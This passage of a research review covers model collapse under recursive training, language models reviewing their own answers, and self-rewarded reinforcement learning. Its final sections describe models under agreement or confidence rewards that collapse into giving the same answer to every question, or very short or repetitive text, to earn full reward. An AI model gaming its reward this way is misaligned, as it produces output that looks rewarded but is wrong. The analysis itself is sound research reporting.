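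This experiment does not cleanly isolate the effect of keeping original data. The models that kept 10% of the original data also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference. Even in the loop that kept none, every generation wrote its text in response to real Wikipedia passages, and the researchers used real validation data to choose which model to build on. A loop with no real data might have done worse.

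Shumailov and colleagues mostly threw away the old data in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unrealistic, because generated text on the internet is added to the human text already there. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of the same size. In one version, the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other, the next model trained on the original stories plus all the stories generated since.

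The table gives each model's average log-loss on stories from the original source that it had not seen, so lower is better.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, data accumulated | Fourth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

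By the tenth generation, the GPT-2 model with replaced data had reached a loss of 2.91, and its perplexity had risen from about 6 to about 18. Sampling more conservatively, so that the models mostly produced their most likely words, raised the tenth-generation loss to 9.85 with replacement but made almost no difference with accumulation.

Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on, which might have explained the result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a version in which each generation trained on a set as large as the accumulated one but generated entirely by the latest model. The GPT-2 model's loss still rose, to 2.18 by the fourth generation, so the extra data helps but keeping the old data matters too.

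The accumulating models got slightly better, even though their own stories can't add information about the original ones. The likely reason is that the first models hadn't finished learning from the data they had, and more computation made better use of it. Most of the models went through their data only once, so a larger set meant more training. In a test with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss by 0.28 when each model made one pass over its data, but by only 0.12 when each made three.

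Results for other kinds of model were more mixed. A model that generates the shapes of molecules held steady with accumulated data and got worse with replaced data. An image generator trained on faces ended up producing essentially a single face when its data were replaced. With accumulated data it kept the main differences between faces, but its error still rose slowly, and rarer details such as glasses largely disappeared. Alemohammad and colleagues had concluded from a similar experiment that keeping the real data only delays the decline, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the curve from that experiment as leveling off. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "model collapse" for several things, including unlimited growth in error and a narrowing to a few outputs. A coin model that receives one outside toss per generation avoids the narrowing but is still inaccurate.

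### Why old data help, and when they don't

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the benefit with a case simple enough to solve exactly, in which each model fits a straight-line relation to data and then generates noisy data for the next. If new data replace old, every generation adds its own error to what it inherited, and after n generations the expected squared error is n times that of the first model. If data accumulate, the batch added in generation i makes up only 1/i of the total, and its noise contributes only 1/i² as much. The error is then

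first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, replacing the data multiplies the error by 100, while accumulating it multiplies the error by 1.63. Training on a dataset as large as the accumulated one, but written entirely by the latest model, multiplies the error by about 5.2, and that figure keeps growing slowly with further generations.

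The coin behaves in much the same way. Suppose the model starts with ten tosses of a real coin, adds ten of its own in each generation, and always sets p to the share of heads among all the tosses so far. The first few generations move p a little, and later ones hardly at all. Over infinitely many generations, the model loses about 6% of the variety it had after the real tosses, while a model that replaces its data each generation loses all of it. But adding tosses doesn't bring the model closer to the truth. If seven of the ten real tosses came up heads, p stays at 0.7 on average. For a fair coin, the typical error starts at 0.16, because there are only ten real tosses, and rises to 0.20.

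Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, ask how far this protection extends. In their setting the model starts with n real examples and adds n of its own in each generation, so after a thousand generations only about a thousandth of the data is real. They prove that, under certain conditions, the error with high probability stays below a constant times

√(log(4d/δ) / n)

where d is the number of parameters and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. The number of generations doesn't appear in it. It matters only for how large n has to be, and even there it has little effect, since going from a thousand generations to a million raises the required n by a factor of 16 at most.

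The main condition is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in what the model produces. Barzilai and Shamir show that some such condition is needed. They construct a model family that learns very well from real data but can still collapse in the second generation, even with all the real data in the training set. In their example, the real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model fits them almost perfectly, but a tiny error in one parameter makes it occasionally produce a number between 2 and 3. About one time in five, the data for the second generation include at least one such number.

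The model family allows the second model to put an extremely tall, narrow spike of probability exactly on the stray number by increasing the same parameter. This raises the likelihood so much that one spurious example outweighs all the real ones, and maximum likelihood estimation moves the model far from the truth. In a second construction, a single model family eventually collapses however large n is, and increasing n may barely delay the collapse.

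Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge that nobody would build such a model on purpose. They think that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately, and that this kind of collapse is unlikely without very abrupt behavior. That seems reasonable, and the experiments with small language models agree with it, but they don't prove it. The examples do show that keeping the original data doesn't always prevent collapse.

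### Filtering what the model writes

Companies that train on generated data usually filter it first, and the filter can bring in outside information even when the model writes every example. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies an ideal filter that has access to the true answer to every question. The model trains only on answers that the filter accepts as close enough to the truth.

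Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, but a model's answers scatter around 12 with a standard deviation of 4, and a filter accepts only those between 9 and 11. About 17% of the answers pass, and their average is 10.04, so one round of filtering removes 98% of the error without revealing the right answer. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, about 2% pass, and their average is 10.8 because nearly all of them are close to 11. The filter can only select from the model's own answers, so it corrects less of the error when those answers cluster tightly around a wrong value.

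Sheen and Zhou prove the corresponding result for models that fit linear relations. If the filter's tolerance is small compared with the scatter of the answers, repeated filtering shrinks the first model's error by a constant factor per round, but if the tolerance is large, the error cannot shrink quickly. They also find that when training can change only some of the model's parameters, tightening the filter reduces the error at first but then increases it, because fewer answers get through and those that do still contain mistakes caused by the fixed parameters.

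Few real filters have access to every correct answer. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals and banks that may not share their records. Each has a small, unrepresentative set of real data and keeps the generated records that look most like its own. The records it keeps may all be perfectly realistic, but the paper proves that a filter that always favors examples near some ideal will drive variety to zero, even if the data accumulate and the original data stay in the pool.

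Keeping all the earlier data protects a model from random errors, which partly cancel, but a filter pushes in the same direction every time. Suppose a model generates values that follow a bell curve, and a filter keeps the quarter of them closest to the center. The standard deviation of the accepted values is 18% of what it was before filtering. If each generation adds a large batch of accepted values to all the earlier data, only about 1% of the original variance remains after 100 generations. Without the filter, large batches would preserve nearly all of it. If the filter instead keeps the values closest to some other point, the average also moves toward that point.

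Qiao and colleagues also tested filters on image generators for ten generations, using skewed sets of real images as references. The original images were not in the training pool, so this tests the filters more than retention. They measured the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, choosing images at random gave a distance of 106. Two filters that compared the images with the skewed references did worse, at 115 and 116. A third, which ignored the references and picked typical images from groups within the generated set, gave 102. All three covered less of the variety in the real images than random choice did. On a set of celebrity faces, all three beat random choice, so a biased filter can be better or worse than none. The best results on both sets came from two methods that combined the references of ten data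 holders without exchanging the raw images, which gave distances of 71 and 85 on CIFAR-10.

Both kinds of filter use information from outside the model. Sheen and Zhou's filter checks whether each answer is correct, while a hospital's filter compares each record with the patients the hospital happens to have. The hospital's criterion is wrong because a record of a rare disease can fail the check just for being rare.

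### Errors and changes that retained data cannot reveal

Retained data keep the mistakes they had when they were collected. In the formula for mixing outside data with a model's output, P can be the distribution of a retained data set instead of the true distribution, and the model then converges to that data set, including its errors. The TinyStories experiment illustrates how little the method depends on the data being right. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, wrote the "real" stories in the experiment. These stories came from outside the loop, so they could keep the small models from drifting, but if GPT-4 had a habit of ending every story with a moral, accumulation would have preserved the habit.

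An old data set also cannot show that the world has changed. A model anchored to an encyclopedia from 2020 would keep naming Nur-Sultan as the capital of Kazakhstan, although the city took back its old name, Astana, in 2022. If someone swapped the real coin for one that lands heads 30% of the time, the ten retained tosses would never reveal it. A model that makes 1,000 tosses of its own per generation and receives ten from the new coin would cover half the distance to the new value in about 70 generations, but its estimate would keep wandering by about 0.1.

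Keeping all the old data can even slow the adjustment. If the pool holds 1,000 real tosses from before the swap, the new coin must be tossed another 1,000 times to move the average halfway to its own rate. Old data dilutes accurate new information as well as the model's own noise. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers need continued access to the original data and new data that language models did not write.

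## A language model that reviews its own answers

Retraining changes a model permanently, but a model can also try to improve a single answer by rereading it. Usually, the model answers a question, criticizes its answer, and then answers again with the criticism included in its input. Some versions combine the last two steps, and many repeat the cycle. If a system trains on its revised answers or runs its revised code, it keeps whatever errors the review missed or introduced.

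Researchers call a review "intrinsic" if the model sees only the question and its own text, so it both proposes the answers and judges them. In other versions, the model also gets a search result, a calculator's output, or a comparison with the known answer. The prompts can be identical in both cases, so the outside help is easy to overlook.

### The answer key in the early results

In 2023 several papers reported that language models improved considerably by criticizing their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that two well-known methods had relied on an answer key. The program running the experiment compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the cycle of review as soon as they matched, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

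Huang and colleagues ran the procedure on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without the answer key. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | With key, up to two rounds | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
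| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

An answer key can produce gains like these without any skill at reviewing. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so someone who knows that one is wrong has a 50% chance of finding the right one with two guesses among the other four. Guessing this way on GPT-3.5's wrong answers would have raised its score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

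Without an answer key, the drop in accuracy varies a lot. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is much larger, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a review led the model toward other options that looked relevant.

Review corrected GPT-3.5's answer to one of the math problems but made it abandon a right answer to another. In the first, Christina has invited 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. The bags are $2 each. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absent guests twice and answered $18, then corrected this to $24 on review. In the second, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and yogurts are sold at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that he spends $75, but on review it reported a mistake in the calculation and changed its answer.

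A review prompt can also add outside information by describing the task better than the first prompt did. In one task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt did not clearly say that it had to use all of them. Review raised the share of concepts the model used from 53% to 61%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model used 82% on its first attempt, and review lowered this to 75%.

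### Why a second look can work

Rereading an answer can help a model use information it already has, although it adds no new information about the world. Suppose a model has to factor 8,633 and proposes 87 × 99. A single multiplication gives 8,613, so the proposal is wrong. Finding the real factors, 89 and 97, takes 24 divisions if the model tries prime numbers in order.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this difference the generation-verification gap. It is roughly how much a model's answers improve on average when each answer is weighted by the model's own verdict on it. If the verdicts are no better than chance, the gap is zero.

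Checking an answer should be much easier than finding one in satisfiability problems, where the model must set each variable to true or false so that every rule in a list, such as "A or not B", holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the list. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models solve such problems and review their answers without outside feedback. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% after one review, with no right answers made wrong, and Mistral Large's rose from 34.6% to 65.0%. On average, review removed about two-thirds of the errors.

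Results on the other tests were weaker. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Gains tended to be larger on BBEH tasks whose answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65), with little or no gain on tasks such as recommending a movie. This correlation is only suggestive, because two other language models rated how checkable each task was.

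A second pass also gives the model more computation, because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token it writes. It can also correct random errors. The model picks its words at random, weighted by probability, so it sometimes picks a wrong one. When asked for Australia's capital, a model that gives "Canberra" a 95% probability will occasionally write "Sydney", but it will probably correct the mistake when it reviews its answer.

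Factual recall is a harder case, because a model that doesn't know a country's capital can't check its answer by calculation. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that it can still be easier to check a fact than to produce it, although an earlier test of one model found no gap between the two.

### The break-even point

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that review fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

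(1 − a) · f − a · s

which is zero when

a = f / (f + s)

Suppose review fixes 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. A model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 gains 12 and loses 6, so it ends with 66. A model that starts with 90 gains 3 and loses 9, so it ends with 84, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. Gains and losses are equal when the initial accuracy is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, and above that level review lowers the score.

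Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if f and s stay the same, accuracy converges to the break-even point over further rounds, wherever it starts. Each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and that point by 1 − f − s, which is 0.6 here.

| Rounds of review | Start at 60% | Start at 90% | Start at 90%, with answer key |
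|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| 2 | 69.6% | 80.4% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 76.2% | 98.3% |
| In the limit | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The answer key sets s to zero, which removes the ceiling on accuracy. Even random guessing would then eventually reach 100%, as long as every right answer had some chance of coming up. Yang and colleagues tested eight models without a key and found that accuracy over five rounds closely followed the formula.

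Measured rates differ widely. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studied 29 models with freely available weights. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on a set of yes-or-no questions both fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers but still gained 25.5 points of accuracy, because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. The 70B model spoiled just 5.4% but lost 1.1 points, because it started at 89.3% accuracy, above its break-even point of 86.5%. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test.

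The larger gain may not mean much. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same 8B model scored 81.6% on a sample of GSM8K problems, so its 17.4% in Zhang's test probably reflects the way it had to answer. If it had started at 81.6% and still corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates, review would have lowered its score by about nine points.

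Tie and colleagues built a benchmark to compare reviews with and without outside tools. On three sets of hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and answered questions to check its own responses. This fixed 40.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. At those rates, the review lowers accuracy if more than 84% of the original answers were right. A method that looked up evidence fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%, which raises this break-even point to 91%. These two methods also differ in other ways, so a closer comparison comes from a third method, Reflexion, which was tested both with and without tools. It lowered several models' average GSM8K score from 86.5% to 67.6% without tools and raised it to 89.9% with them. Models trained to reason at length gained little from any extra review, probably because they already check their work as they go.

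A review that ignores the first answer and answers again has no effect on average. The weak model that says "Canberra" 30% of the time would fix 30% of its wrong answers this way and spoil 70% of its right ones, so its break-even point is 30%, the same as its starting accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to this when Stav and colleagues gave it expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Review spoiled 77% of its right answers and fixed 12% of its wrong ones. Its score still rose from 11% to 13.5% because it had few right answers to spoil, though the gain was not statistically significant.

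Pressing a model to revise its answers can make them worse. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model was told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It abandoned between 22% and 32% of its right answers and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. The message was the same in every case, so it carried no information about which answers needed changing. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave up 4 of 20 correct answers when asked only whether it was sure.

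### When the reviewer shares the misconception

A model that puts 70% of its probability on Sydney as the capital of Australia has a misconception, and the same probabilities shape its review of its answer. It will tend to find reasons for Sydney and to object to Canberra. Suppose it approves 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, each approval multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only about 1.06, so the review provides very little information.

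Language models can, however, correct some errors that somebody else has planted in their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on math problems. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model altered a step, and the first model continued as if it had written the altered text itself. In one case the problem set overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, and the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued for a sentence, noted that the figure in the problem was 1.2, and recalculated.

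The models differed greatly in how often they recovered from a planted error. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 89.3% of GSM8K problems with a planted error, compared with 96.4% without one. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small model Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. The models did correct errors without outside feedback, but the planted errors often contradicted the question. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may be easier to detect than a model's own.

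*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave fourteen models the same planted error either in the user's message or in what appeared to be their own answer. On average, the models corrected the error 64.5% less often when it seemed to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models already had the information they needed but had failed to use it. Tsui attributes this failure to training examples, which rarely show a writer correcting a mistake.

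Errors that the models had made naturally were much harder for them to catch. Even when Tsui presented these errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may again have had the knowledge to catch some of the others without using it. But misconceptions would produce the same result, because a model that has learned a false claim would accept it no matter who appeared to have made it.

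These stubborn errors may make up a larger share of a better model's mistakes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), Li found that GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors on a set of math problems, while a much more accurate DeepSeek model fixed 16.7%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. The evidence is thin, because the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors and fixed about five of them.

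A second model is useful as a reviewer only if it makes different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not reliably select the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate.

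A model may not criticize its own answer usefully even when it is shown the correct one. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, showed eight small models the correct answers to questions they had got wrong and had them write hints that did not reveal the answers. When the models tried again with their own hints, overall accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average. Many of the hints were vague or illogical, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

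### The Mirror Loop study

DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, studied review over many rounds. Three small commercial models worked through 144 sequences of ten rounds each, on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing. In half the sequences, the model had only its previous text and an instruction to improve it. In the other half, it also received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a looked-up fact.

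The main measure was edit distance, which is 0 if two successive versions are identical and close to 1 if they have almost nothing in common. Without an outside check, edit distance fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. It fell by 84% for Claude 3 Haiku, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the sequences with an outside check, it rose by 28%, from 0.148 in the round before the check to 0.190 in the round after it.

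These figures measure how much the text changed, and a perfect reviewer would also leave a correct answer unchanged, for an edit distance of zero. DeVilling reports, without giving figures, that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly when there was no check, which suggests that the models were settling on their errors. The rebound is also hard to interpret, because any new material gives a model something to work into its text, and the study had no comparison in which the added fact was false or irrelevant.

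DeVilling argues that self-review without outside information tends toward a standstill. In an online summary, *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, DeVilling adds that models can correct themselves when they have something outside the text to check against, and that reflection without it is sometimes useful. The break-even formula also predicts that accuracy will stop changing, but at a level that may be higher or lower than where the model began.

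### Real ability or hidden help?

Some researchers see self-correction as a real but limited ability, while others suspect that most reported gains come from unnoticed outside signals. The answer key and the improved prompt support that suspicion. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) adds a less obvious source of error. A marking program looks for the final answer in a model's text and marks the response wrong if the model runs out of space before stating one. A second attempt gives the model another chance to state the answer it had already reached, and the result looks like a correction.

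The researchers distinguished changes between two readable answers from changes in whether the program could read an answer. In 12 test settings where unreadable answers were fairly common, readability accounted for more of the change in accuracy than content did. When the researchers extracted a readable answer from the reasoning the models had already written, a median of 71% of the apparent extra effect disappeared. Among models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, review rarely changed the content of an answer. Smaller models changed the content more, often for the worse.

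Unreadable answers can create apparent losses as well as apparent gains. With the same model and task, changing the prompts could turn a loss into a gain, because the unreadable answers moved from the second attempt to the first. Unreadable answers could also explain some of the decline that Huang and colleagues reported.

The satisfiability results are harder to explain away. Repaired formatting could also fix many answers while spoiling few, but it doesn't obviously explain why gains on other tasks were larger when the answers were easier to check. However, Stav and colleagues did not compare review with using the same computation to make several first attempts and take a vote. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for copies of a model that debated each other. On GSM8K, nine answers from a debate gave 83.0%, while a simple vote among nine answers gave 88.2%.

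Reviewing its own answers seems to help a language model correct only slips and answers to questions that come with constraints it can apply without relying on the belief that produced its answer. Those constraints are a form of grounding, since the rules in a satisfiability problem, for example, come from whoever set it. Most developers no longer rely on unaided review. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that almost every new system bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as a search result, a solver or the result of running code.

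Deciding when to use review also takes outside information, because measuring f and s requires questions with known answers. Zhang used such questions to train a small program that predicts, from a model's first answer, whether revising it will probably help. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% when the program chose which answers to revise. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

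## A model rewarded for agreeing with itself

A mistake that a language model overlooks when reviewing its own answers spoils only one answer, but the same mistake can change the model itself if the model's own judgment supplies the reward in training. Developers usually train reasoning models with an answer key, which is expensive to make and doesn't exist for problems that nobody has solved. Many researchers have therefore tried to train models without one.

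In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) describe a simple way to reward a model for agreeing with itself. In each training step, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 math problems. A program reads the final answers and treats the most common answer to each problem as correct. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The program then compares each reward with the average for that problem. If 20 of the 32 solutions agree, the average is 0.625, so those 20 score about +0.375 and the other 12 about −0.625. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. The updated model's solutions then determine which answers are treated as correct in the next step.

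Other methods reward confidence instead of agreement. They give a higher reward to text to which the model assigned a high probability, so they don't need a vote. With either kind of reward, people write the problems, but the model both generates the answers and evaluates them.

### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the majority vote does to a single problem. If the majority answer has probability p, a complete update changes it to

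p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. With β = 1, the update multiplies the weight of the majority answer by e, or about 2.72, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40% of the time.

| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
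|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| 2 | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% | 2% |

If the right answer is instead the one that starts at 45%, the first update raises it to 69%, which is a real gain. The formula is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which answer is right.

He et al. call this sharpening. They prove that the leading answer's probability approaches 100% if it wins every vote and every update raises its probability. Real training steps complete only part of each update, and luck can decide a close vote. With 32 solutions, the right answer in the table would win the first vote about 38% of the time, and a complete update after that win would raise its probability to 64%.

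He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on 25 math problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. On the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

### Early gains

Sharpening helps if the model's most common answers are mostly right. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models by majority vote on the test questions themselves, without showing them the answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model had started barely above the 25% expected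 from guessing, so its most common answers were often wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on each of three sets of problems and tested it on others. With each set, the model's peak accuracy when trained by voting was roughly double its original accuracy. On two of the sets, training by voting did about as well as training with true answers. On the third, a collection of 17,398 difficult problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of the final performance of training with true answers.

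Sharpening alone can't explain all of this. If training only strengthened the original model's most common answer to each question, the final model couldn't be more accurate than the original model's majority vote. But Zuo and colleagues' model exceeded that limit. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that on MATH-500, the accuracy of the model's majority vote among 64 answers rose from 66.4% to 85.2% during training.

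Part of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. He et al. cite evidence that early gains come from learning to present answers in the right format, which also inflated some of the reported gains from self-review. Qwen models even improve under some rewards unrelated to correctness.

### How wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the parameters that problems share, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step adds up the parameter changes from a whole batch of problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem. The effect of wrong votes depends on whether those in a batch change the parameters in the same direction.

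In the first batch they studied, the vote was wrong on 76 of 256 problems. To simplify, suppose each of the 180 right votes pushes the model one unit forward and each wrong vote pushes it one unit sideways. If the sideways pushes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about √76, or 9 units, compared with 76 units if they all point the same way.

The measurements fit the first case. On five models, after a correction for sampling noise, the average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers. In the first batch, the combined update favored the right answer on 82% of the problems where the vote was wrong.

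Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted true labels. They then measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 if the two have the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and negative if they oppose each other. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping 20% by solution length lowered it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way lowered it to −0.13. Voting errors behaved like the random flips.

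Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can correct answers that it originally favored. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the original model's vote was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on other problems, the model's vote was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation in the vote would produce.

The evidence covers only short training runs of one model, and training with true answers still worked better than voting. It raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for voting. Wilson and colleagues also expect voting to fail when many questions involve the same misconception. For example, a model that assumes a country's largest city is its capital would choose Sydney for Australia, Istanbul for Turkey and Toronto for Canada, and these errors would accumulate.

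### The same answer to every question

When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on DAPO, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as its reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

That behavior earns full reward. A model that answers each question correctly 80% of the time gets an average reward of about 0.8. A model that answers "7" to everything always agrees with itself, so it gets 1, the same as a model that is always right. Once all 32 solutions agree, each reward equals the average, so training has nothing to strengthen or weaken and the model is stuck, like a retrained coin that always lands heads.

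He and colleagues tested five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and performance rose and then fell with all of them. They varied the main training settings, but nearly every combination eventually failed, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps. Performance fell most slowly with majority voting and one of the confidence measures. A reward equal to the probability of the whole text made answers very short. If every word has a probability of 90%, a ten-word answer has a probability of 35%, while a hundred-word answer has less than 0.003%. Rewards based on average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four confidence rewards on programming problems and also found early gains, followed by a growing risk of reinforcing wrong solutions.

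The number of training problems can affect whether training collapses. In He and colleagues' experiments, training by majority vote on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model quickly learns to give the same answer every time to each problem in a small set, after which training stops changing it. With a large set, training on new problems keeps rewarding any habit that makes answers agree.

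Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this into a mathematical model. Each question has two options, and the model answers it three times. If its favorite option has probability p, the average push toward that option is proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is zero at 50%, strongest at 79% and weaker above that. Suppose half the questions lean toward "yes" and half toward "no", all at 60%. The push on each half is 0.048, so the two pushes cancel on any shared parameter. If chance then moves every question slightly toward "yes", the first half might be at 65% and the second at 55%. Their pushes become 0.068 and 0.025, which moves the shared parameter further toward "yes". The imbalance grows until the model answers "yes" to everything.

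The imbalance shrinks when the answers are already confident. If both halves start at 90% and the same kind of disturbance leaves them at 92% and 88%, the push is 0.062 on the first half and 0.080 on the second, so the second catches up.

The model collapses if a shared bias grows too large before every question passes 79%. Each question's own parameters change only when that question comes up, so with more questions it takes longer for all of them to pass 79%. The shared parameters change at every step, so this delay gives a shared bias more time to grow. In one set of Ding's simulations, where the initial vote was right on 80% of questions, the threshold for collapse was about 536 questions. Accuracy stayed near its starting level with far fewer questions than that and fell to 50% with far more. Doubling the influence of the shared parameter would cut the threshold to roughly a quarter.

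Ding also trained small neural networks to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. Networks designed without any parameter that could push all answers the same way never collapsed, but they did collapse when such a parameter was added. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. One network that looked safe at the start collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

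The results from Ding and from Wilson and colleagues seem to conflict, possibly because they describe different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues analyzed the first 20 steps, when voting errors had almost no common direction. Even then, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have.

### Making the useful phase last longer

Because accuracy rises before it falls, one remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their true answers to find the training step where accuracy peaked. Accuracy on other tests was close to its best at the same step. The true answers were never part of the reward, but they provided outside information about when the reward had stopped being useful.

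Several other remedies also help, though not all of them bring in outside information.

| Remedy | Result | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the accuracy peak on a small labeled set | Kept most of the gain | True answers |
| Use the easiest third of problems, chosen by the model's true success rate | No collapse in three passes through the data | True answers |
| Use the easiest third, chosen by the size of the majority | No collapse in three passes | None |
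| Take votes from a frozen copy of the original model | More stable, with similar accuracy | None |
| Get true answers to selected problems | Much less collapse | True answers |
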